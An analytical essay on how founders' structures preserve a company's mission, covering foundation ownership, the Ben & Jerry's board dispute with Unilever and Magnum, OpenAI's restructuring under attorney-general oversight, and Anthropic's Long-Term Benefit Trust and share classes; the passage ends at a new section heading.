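In *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that companies that changed their founders' way of organising lost more employees, especially long-serving ones, and that this turnover hurt their later performance. Hannan, Baron and two colleagues reported in 2006 that such companies were also more likely to fail. One plausible reason for the turnover is that people had joined, and stayed, because they liked the original arrangement. Employees can therefore defend a founder's way of organising even without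 a formal vote.

Founding teams also influence the management teams that follow them. In *Founding the Future* (2008), Christine Beckman and Burton studied the same Silicon Valley companies and found that founding teams with experience in only a few fields, say engineering but not sales or finance, had trouble adding managers from the fields they lacked. Teams with broader experience tended to raise venture capital and go public sooner.

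These findings have two selection problems. The project left out companies that failed before they had ten employees, so it couldn't measure how often a founder's model causes a company to fail in its first months. Companies in trouble are also more likely to try something new. If a start-up is losing customers, replaces its commitment model with strict rules and fails a year later, the lost customers may explain both the new rules and the failure. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but a chief executive often knows about trouble before it appears in any data.

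Looking only at companies that have survived can make missions seem more durable than they are. Suppose 100 companies start with a social mission and half of them drop it. After thirty years, 20 of the 50 that kept it are still in business, compared with 10 of the 50 that dropped it. Someone who studied only the 30 survivors would find that two thirds had kept their mission, although only half of the original companies did. If keeping a mission made companies more likely to fail, studying only survivors would make missions seem less durable than they are.

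### Companies that a foundation owns

A founder who doubts that habit will preserve a mission can give the company an owner whose job is to preserve it. In Denmark, many businesses belong to industrial foundations, which have no owners. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

Foundation ownership lasts well. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and three colleagues compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others. They found that foundations were more stable owners, and that their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen performed no worse than other listed companies. This is a little surprising, because a foundation's board members don't get rich if the company does well.

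The survival evidence doesn't prove that foundations keep companies alive. Founders usually give a foundation a company that is already successful, so the foundation starts with a business that has outlived most of its rivals. A fair comparison would match foundation-owned companies with others that were equally old and profitable at the time of the gift.

Foundation ownership may also last because the foundation and the investors want much the same thing. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, make this argument about Novo Nordisk and Hershey, the American chocolate company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes are to give the company a stable basis and to fund medical research, hospital work and other good causes. It can achieve the first by keeping control of the board, and it needs the company's profits for the rest. At Hershey, a charitable trust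 holds about 80% of the votes and appoints every director. The trustees have to keep money flowing to a school, and the directors have to put shareholders first because Hershey is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so selling more chocolate helps both groups meet their duties.

In 2002 the trustees of the Hershey trust tried to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey company so that the school's money would not all depend on one company. The share price jumped, but Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust's control of Hershey therefore lasted partly because a public official opposed the trustees' attempt to sell.

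### Ben & Jerry's and the board of 2000

At Ben & Jerry's, the owner and the people guarding the mission wanted different things. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, give the fullest account of the resulting conflict. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He doesn't say which side hired him, which is a reason to treat the paper's judgments of the two sides with some caution.

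Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They took it public in 1984 but kept control through shares with extra votes. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and potential buyers were interested. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to a board that could overrule it on some matters.

Independent directors held nine of the board's eleven seats and chose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two, one of them with the chief executive. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing, according to a clause that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the charity that the company funds, quotes in a court filing.

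The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. They also divided up the company's charitable gifts. Unilever kept all other powers, including the power to appoint the chief executive. All the staff ultimately reported to the chief executive, so the directors had no employees to carry out their decisions.

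For two decades Unilever and the company's directors settled their differences in private. Naming ice cream flavours after progressive causes probably helped the company's sales, but at least one dispute involved substantial money. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would betray the social mission, and by their account Unilever backed down. At other times the directors considered suing.

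### How the arrangement broke down

Anuradha Mittal became chair of Ben & Jerry's board in 2018. In 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a line to the announcement, against the board's wishes, saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board publicly disowned that line the same day. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors could not have ended sales only in the settlements, because Israeli law bars a seller from refusing customers by location.

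At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Senators demanded an investigation, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely, without a licence, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted him to stop within six months.

The independent directors, like the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, had no financial reason to give way. Unilever responded by moving the disputed business out of their control.

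The board sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled in December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to its reasonable consent. It later promised another $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or benefit them directly. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal picked, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again. It has accused Unilever of withholding payments and of censoring its statements, including protests against the war in Gaza and criticism of President Trump, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Unilever denied the censorship.

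In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. It kept a 19.9% stake, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. During the spin-off, Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws, the internal rules that rank below a charter, to limit independent directors to nine years. The limit counted years already served, so it ended the terms of Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Six of the eight board members had left by January 2026, and the other two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

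Magnum had left the clause on removing directors in place but found a way around it. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), the former directors called this a purge, while Unilever called it a lawful use of the governance rules.

The directors' legal rights turned out to be weaker than both sides had assumed. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of their claims and part of an eighth, ruling that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation could sue on the company's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The 2000 merger agreement lets Ben & Jerry's itself seek a court order to enforce it. But if the directors can't sue in the company's name, that decision falls to people the owner appoints, who are unlikely to sue the owner.

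Ben & Jerry's independent board still exists, but the unbroken line of directors choosing their own successors has ended. Magnum had said it would appoint a new chair, who would then choose the other independent directors. Mirza (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* that three more directors joined in August 2026, with backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice.

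Some of the effect has survived too. Cohen complains that the company now shies away from criticising the Trump administration. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a company spokesman responds by citing voting rights, refugees and a "Fudge Fascism" campaign tied to a new flavour. Magnum has a commercial reason to continue this activism, because Ben & Jerry's is known for it. If the new directors opposed a profitable decision, as their predecessors did over the Waterbury factory, that would be stronger evidence that the mission has lasted.

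In October 2026, Ben & Jerry's founders, Cohen and Greenfield, were exploring a deal to separate the company from Magnum and give employees shares, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. Magnum replied that the company is not for sale. The founders had extra votes until 2000 and could have refused any buyer, but Cohen says he can now only try to build public pressure.

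### How much two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter use the case to argue against what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people whom investors can't replace and who may put a mission ahead of profit. Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little for the mission, because the company needs investors and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter think the guardians may also do too much. Since nobody can dismiss them for getting it wrong, or measure a benefit to society well enough to reward them for producing it, they might harm investors and defeat their own purpose.

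They find only two companies where investors had no way to remove such guardians, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and count both as failures. Anthropic doesn't qualify because a large enough majority of stockholders can override its trust. Two cases leave the yearly risk of failure very uncertain. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement ran for about 21 years before its public breakdown and OpenAI's for about four, which makes two failures in 25 company-years. If the risk is constant, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29% a year. Roughly four in five such arrangements would last twenty years at the low end of that range, and almost none would at the high end.

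Fried and Reiter set aside Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the mission and the investors' interests mostly align there. That leaves companies where the two conflict sharply, so it isn't surprising that those companies had disputes. To tell whether the guardians made things worse, we would need to compare these companies with others that had equally costly missions but nobody to defend them. Many of those probably dropped the mission without a lawsuit or a headline, so they are hard to find.

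The harm to investors is also uncertain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity costs. They also mention the chief executive's departure, but that followed a failed attempt to buy a large healthcare business. The state divestments and the lawsuits are much easier to trace to the boycott.

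They argue more convincingly that the directors defeated their own purpose in Israel. But they also argue that the dispute had nothing to do with the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability, charitable giving and growth hormones in milk. If that's right, the directors' failure in Israel tells us little about how well they had guarded the mission that the 2000 agreement protected.

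Magnum blames one person, Mittal, who it alleges was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She had already sued Unilever for defamation, accusing it of a campaign to push her off the board, as Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports. Even if Magnum is right, the structure mattered, because only her fellow independent directors could have removed her. Mittal joined the board in 2008, so if the 2000 agreement had included a nine-year limit, she would have left in 2017, the year before she became chair. The independent directors would still have chosen her replacement.

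## How OpenAI's nonprofit origin constrained its restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit has more powerful defenders than Ben & Jerry's, whose former directors could not sue on its behalf. State attorneys general can sue to protect a charity's assets, and in 2025 two of them got OpenAI to drop a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

### Why founders and investors cannot waive a charity's purpose

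A charity must use its assets for the purpose in its charter. Suppose three engineers set up a nonprofit to write free software for schools, and donors give it $10 million. Five years later the software is worth a fortune, and the engineers agree to turn the nonprofit into a company and split the shares. They have no right to give themselves the software, because nobody owns a nonprofit. If they had founded an ordinary company and still owned all of it, their agreement would be enough.

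A charity's beneficiaries, such as schoolchildren, are unlikely to sue, so the law makes a public official responsible for protecting the charity. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. The California Attorney General (2025) set out this authority in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. California would therefore keep its authority if OpenAI reincorporated in another state, and moving OpenAI's offices would not end Delaware's oversight.

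The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit choose their own successors and could approve a new structure by themselves, but an attorney general, who is responsible for protecting charities, could still object. Investors could not lawfully pay the attorney general to drop an objection the way they can pay a controlling founder to give up her votes. They could only offer the charity a better deal and hope that the attorney general accepted it.

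This protection depends on an official who is willing to use it. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so the person enforcing the law can change without any change in the law itself.

### From a nonprofit laboratory to a capped-profit company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its goal was to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Fried and Reiter). Musk gave $38 million in the early years (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). In early 2018 he proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026), and he left the board that year.

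The directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019, to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, they moved the business and all its employees into a new for-profit subsidiary. In this "capped-profit" company, investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. With a cap of ten times, an investor who had put in $1 million and was due $25 million in profits would keep $10 million, and the nonprofit would get $15 million.

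The nonprofit kept control of the business, and OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". But under pressure from the cost of research, OpenAI dropped the words about being unconstrained by financial return from its mission statement.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's nonprofit status probably required the nonprofit's directors, or people they appointed, to run the new subsidiary. If so, the 2015 decision to form a nonprofit limited what OpenAI could offer investors in 2019. Microsoft eventually owned 49% of the subsidiary but could not remove any director.

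### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

The nonprofit still controlled the business after the crisis of November 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace this structure with "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The business would become a public benefit corporation with no profit cap, and the nonprofit would own a "significant" stake but no longer control the company. OpenAI proposed this partly because the Japanese investment group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

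Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI intended to convert. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

In May 2025 OpenAI revised its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control, though the profit cap would still be removed. Fried and Reiter report that OpenAI told its employees it had made this decision after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices. The Delaware Department of Justice likewise says that Jennings and Bonta prompted the change. Jennings, as an elected official, has a reason to exaggerate her influence, but OpenAI had much less reason to exaggerate it for her, so the account is believable.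 OpenAI did not concede the critics' wider case. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it wrote to Bonta on 15 May that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

A compromise was possible because SoftBank's condition concerned the profit cap, while the attorneys general wanted the nonprofit to keep control. If SoftBank had also demanded an end to nonprofit control, OpenAI would have had to risk losing either the investment or the attorneys general's cooperation.

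### What the Foundation received

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation holds the company's Class N shares, which let it appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

The Foundation also received about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Microsoft's stake was 27%, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

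The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint every director is a class right, so it doesn't shrink when OpenAI sells new shares, but its 26% stake does. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation included the new money and all the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%.

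Replacing the profit cap with a fixed stake could help or hurt the nonprofit, depending on how much money OpenAI makes. As a hypothetical example, suppose the cap would have limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion. This example ignores the right to extra shares and any ordinary stake the nonprofit had before.

| Total value for OpenAI's owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
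| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.8 trillion | Nothing | $0.21 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stake gives the charity more than the profit cap would have if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but less if AI turns out to be so profitable that returns would have exceeded the cap many times over, which is the case the cap was meant for. The charity therefore exchanged a large part of what it had been promised in the most extreme outcome for something more certain.

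### What the attorneys general secured, and what could undo it

Neither attorney general formally approved the restructuring. They agreed not to object, in return for commitments that OpenAI made to each state.

| What OpenAI agreed to | What could end or weaken it |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation may give up its Class N shares |
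| The company needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell itself or harm the rights of the Class N shares | The Foundation may approve |
| On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission | A charter amendment with the Foundation's approval |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model | A change to the committee's authority, with advance notice to both states |
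| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes | California and OpenAI may end the memorandum by written agreement |

Both states' documents describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Other shareholders may therefore also be able to remove a director, though the Foundation would choose the replacement.

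The safety rule is stronger than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, but it covers less than the rule it replaced. In OpenAI's capped-profit company, the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Now it takes precedence only on safety and security, and on everything else directors have the usual duty to balance profit against other interests. Directors deciding whether to delay a model that could help criminals break into hospitals could not weigh the lost revenue, though they could weigh revenue when setting the price of ChatGPT. The company's charter also protects directors from liability for following the safety rule, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue over a costly delay.

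The safety committee existed before the attorneys general imposed their conditions. The nonprofit's board had set out the committee's authority in September 2024 and could have withdrawn it. The memorandum with the California Attorney General made the committee harder to weaken by requiring a contract in which the company gives it an effective right of approval. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its first chair under the new structure, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings. Because the two boards overlap heavily, the memorandum gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least one more Foundation director served only on the Foundation's board.

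The weak point in most of these terms is that the Foundation can consent to changes. It can approve a new mission, a sale or a change to its own rights, and under the memorandum its board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N shares' rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

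Bonta or his successor could use the three weeks' notice to go to court, though the notice doesn't give them a veto. The notice period doesn't start until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost of any experts the attorney general hires. Bonta also made his decision not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

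The memorandum has no expiry date, unlike some of OpenAI's commercial agreements. Under the deal that accompanied the restructuring, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods only until 2030, according to Fortune (2025). Those rights end sooner if it is verified that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can).

Critics disagreed about how much OpenAI's concessions mattered. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the conversion, counted 20 of them. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first plan. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever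 imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the board's attempt to do so in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but the attempt's failure gives Weissman's view some support.

### Musk's lawsuit

A donor may also try to enforce a charity's purpose. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024, dropped the case in June and filed a similar one in August. He accused them of stealing a charity. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, order the return of more than $130 billion to the nonprofit and undo the restructuring.

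The attorneys general's decisions did not settle Musk's case. The memorandum with California expressly leaves other litigation unaffected, and his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told Bloomberg that the officials "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct".

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Because he sued in August 2024, he could not rely on harm before August 2021 for the first claim or August 2022 for the second. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that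 he had known about the conduct by 2021.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, but the jury did not need to weigh their testimony. We can therefore infer little from the verdict about whether the restructuring was lawful.

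Musk's case suggests that donors are poorly placed to stop a gradual change. In 2019 he could see that OpenAI's subsidiary had a profit cap and was controlled by a nonprofit, which might not have seemed worth a lawsuit. By the time OpenAI proposed to remove both, he had lost the right to sue over the subsidiary's creation. Attorneys general, however, can ask to see a transaction before it happens, as Jennings did.

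Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July 2026 the International Business Times still reported only that he had vowed to appeal. xAI had already appealed to the same court in a separate dispute with OpenAI over trade secrets.

### Supervision and a possible listing

California continues to supervise OpenAI after the restructuring. Under the memorandum, members of one of the Foundation's board committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

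The next large test may be a stock market listing. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it said that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told employees that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman said in September that it would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). On 4 November Brockman also estimated 2027 but set no date (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

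After a listing, the Foundation would keep its rights for as long as it held its Class N shares. New shareholders who wanted to remove those rights would have to persuade the Foundation, and California would have its 21 days to respond. A listing might still strain the arrangement more, because public investors could see daily how much a delayed product had cost them.

### Was it the origin or the regulators?

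Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's nonprofit is still in control, and the arrangement "can't easily be discarded," because OpenAI began as a nonprofit that Delaware and California regulate. Another explanation gives more weight to the choices Jennings and Bonta made in 2025.

To judge the first explanation, suppose the same people had founded OpenAI in 2015 as an ordinary Delaware company with the same stated mission. Musk's $38 million would probably have bought him shares and votes, so the other founders might have found it harder to refuse him in 2018. Microsoft could have asked for votes too. If SoftBank had then demanded a new structure in 2024, the board and a majority of the shareholders could have agreed to it. The attorneys general would have had no charitable assets to protect, and so no reason to review the deal.

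If OpenAI had been founded as a public benefit corporation, that status would have done little to constrain its restructuring, since an ordinary charter amendment can now end it. A nonprofit would then have controlled the company only if the founders had chosen that structure, and investors might have persuaded them not to.

If OpenAI had been founded as an ordinary business, it might not have attracted the same researchers or grown into the same company. But in almost any version of that history, it could have restructured in 2025 without asking two state officials first, which is good evidence for Fried and Reiter's argument.

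OpenAI's nonprofit origin doesn't explain the terms of the restructuring, though. The profit cap was as much a part of the old structure as nonprofit control, but the attorneys general let OpenAI remove the cap. In her review, Jennings treated control of the company and a fair financial deal for the charity as separate aims. A different official might have cared mainly about the money and let the nonprofit give up control for a larger stake. A stricter one might have agreed with Not For Private Gain that the final version was still contrary to the mission, and gone to court.

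California also had its own interests. Six of the nine recitals that open the memorandum are about jobs, taxes and OpenAI's other ties to the state, and the first commitment is to keep both headquarters there. An attorney general more worried about OpenAI leaving could have accepted the December 2024 plan.

Both 2015 and 2025 meet the test for critical junctures if the outcome of interest is who appoints the directors. In 2015 the founders could have chosen almost any legal form. Once the nonprofit had accepted donations, they could no longer turn it into a business for themselves just by agreeing among themselves. By 2025 OpenAI had published a plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general could have allowed it. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the directors, but for several months it came close to losing it.

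## How Anthropic built its own controls and revised them up to its listing

Anthropic's founders set it up as a for-profit company in 2021, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. No law obliged the founders to share control with anyone except investors, but they chose to add a control of their own, an independent trust that can elect most of the directors. The company has revised this arrangement twice since, most recently for its stock market listing in November 2026.

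A company creates a binding control on itself by giving someone outside its control a power that it can't take back alone. A promise to put safety first doesn't do this, and neither does a charter clause while the founders own every share, because nobody else has to agree to its removal. A binding control also protects the founders' mistakes, so most people who create one keep a way to override it, and the control is only as strong as the rules about who may use that override.

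### The design of 2023

In 2021, Anthropic wrote the first version of its controls, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its Series A, its first large round of outside investment. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic spent the time looking for weaknesses in the design, according to its later announcement of the result. By then the committee had become the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create special shares for the trust, called Class T.

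This was a midstream change, since outside investors already owned part of the company. It was easier than most such changes because the Series A investors had accepted the principle two years earlier. Investors also got a new board seat in return, for a director elected by those who bought in the Series C round or later.

According to the company's outside lawyers (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*), the Class T shares first let the trustees elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic wanted simple governance while it was young, and it expected checks on its power to matter more as its technology affected more people. Phasing in the trustees' power also gave it time to fix mistakes.

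Under the charter's last stage, the trust would gain its third seat on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from Delaware in 2024 and wrote about it on his site (ailabwatch, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*). A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, quotes the clause. The funding condition was met first, so the trust gained the right to that seat in November 2024, two and a half years before the deadline. New funding brought the trust's majority forward in this case, though it often weakens early control rights.

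The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. For example, under the 2024 charter Anthropic had to give them five days' notice before it sold or transferred stock carrying half the votes or more. This notice doesn't let them veto the sale, but they can ask the directors they elected to oppose it. They also have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so they would have to go through the board.

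Five trustees without a financial interest in Anthropic run the trust. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who still chairs the trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive before electing their successors. They can request information from the company, which may refuse in some cases, for instance to keep customers' data confidential.

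In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue the trustees if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to sue. The trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

### The override and its critics

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and thought it unlikely that anyone would get such a design right at the first attempt. Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the trust or its rights:

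- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the board agree to it. This route closes once the trustees can elect a majority of the board, presumably because they would then be choosing the people on the other side of the bargain.
- A large enough majority of stockholders approves the change without the trustees.

The third route is the override. Stein-Perlman found the required majorities in the charter. Stockholders could either win separate votes in three groups or win a single combined vote by a much larger majority.

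| Votes needed to change the trust's rights in the charter | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes: founders' voting stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A stock | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or one vote of all voting stock, without Class T | 75% | 85% |

If seven founders had held equal amounts of the founders' stock, four could have carried their group's vote before November 2025, and six would have had to agree afterwards. The single vote did not require the founders' separate consent, but under the later rule anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block it.

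Changing these parts of the charter also required approval from 75% of the directors. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so at least two of the trust's three directors would have had to vote to weaken the trust.

Stein-Perlman had earlier written an essay called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and the charter reassured him only slightly. He thought the thresholds that applied until November 2025 were low, and he couldn't judge the later ones without knowing who held the stock. The trust had also elected its first director months later than planned. His main concern was the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. He suspected that it gave the company and its stockholders most of their power over the trust, especially through their right to enforce it.

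The concern about enforcement is reasonable. The trust's purpose includes balancing stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit, so an investor could argue in court that trustees who held back a profitable product had neglected part of their job. The investor might lose, but trustees who expected a lawsuit might decide against holding the product back. The charter was much better protected, because amending it against the trust required the votes of directors the trust had chosen.

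Fried and Reiter think the override protects investors and weakens the guardians. Stein-Perlman agrees that it weakens them, but he worries about what happens to the trust, while Fried and Reiter worry about what an unchecked trust could do. The override may also have helped the trust survive, since investors who had a way out had less reason to demand the trust's removal before investing.

### Five classes of shares

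The board had grown to seven seats by October 2026. The trust elected four directors, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock elected one, according to a pseudonymous LessWrong writer (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). A right to elect a fixed number of directors gives less control as the board grows, so the trust would have lost its majority if it could elect only three of the seven.

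The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 divides the company's common stock into five classes. Lichtenberg notes that only Class A is for sale to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
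| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class N shares let large partners invest without gaining influence over stockholder votes. Google and Amazon hold these shares, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus on his blog, thezvi. The shares generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the exhibits to the prospectus also cap Amazon's stake at 12%.

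The founders' Class F share has no fixed number of votes, unlike the ten-vote shares that founders of other technology companies use. A founder with ten-vote shares has a smaller percentage of the votes whenever the company issues ordinary shares, and she loses votes when she sells her own. If Anthropic's other stockholders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion, and if the company issues another 5 billion Class A shares, it carries about 15.06 billion. The founders' majority therefore doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports from the prospectus.

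Each founder who remains a member of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can decide a stockholder vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone has control.

The seven founders' ownership is small compared with their votes. Together they had about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, according to the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the listing price, this is about 13% of the company, or 9% counting every employee's options and stock awards. Both figures are slightly high because the holdings include shares that Dario Amodei votes for others. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times.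 After giving it away, they would own roughly 2% of the company but still have 50.1% of the general votes.

Under Bebchuk and Roe's blocking condition, a controller who owns 10% of a company refuses a change unless it adds at least $9 of value for every $1 of private benefits she would lose. A controller who owns 2% refuses unless it adds at least $49. The founders' private benefits could include satisfaction from running the company according to its mission, so higher profits alone are unlikely to persuade them to give up control.

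### When the founders leave

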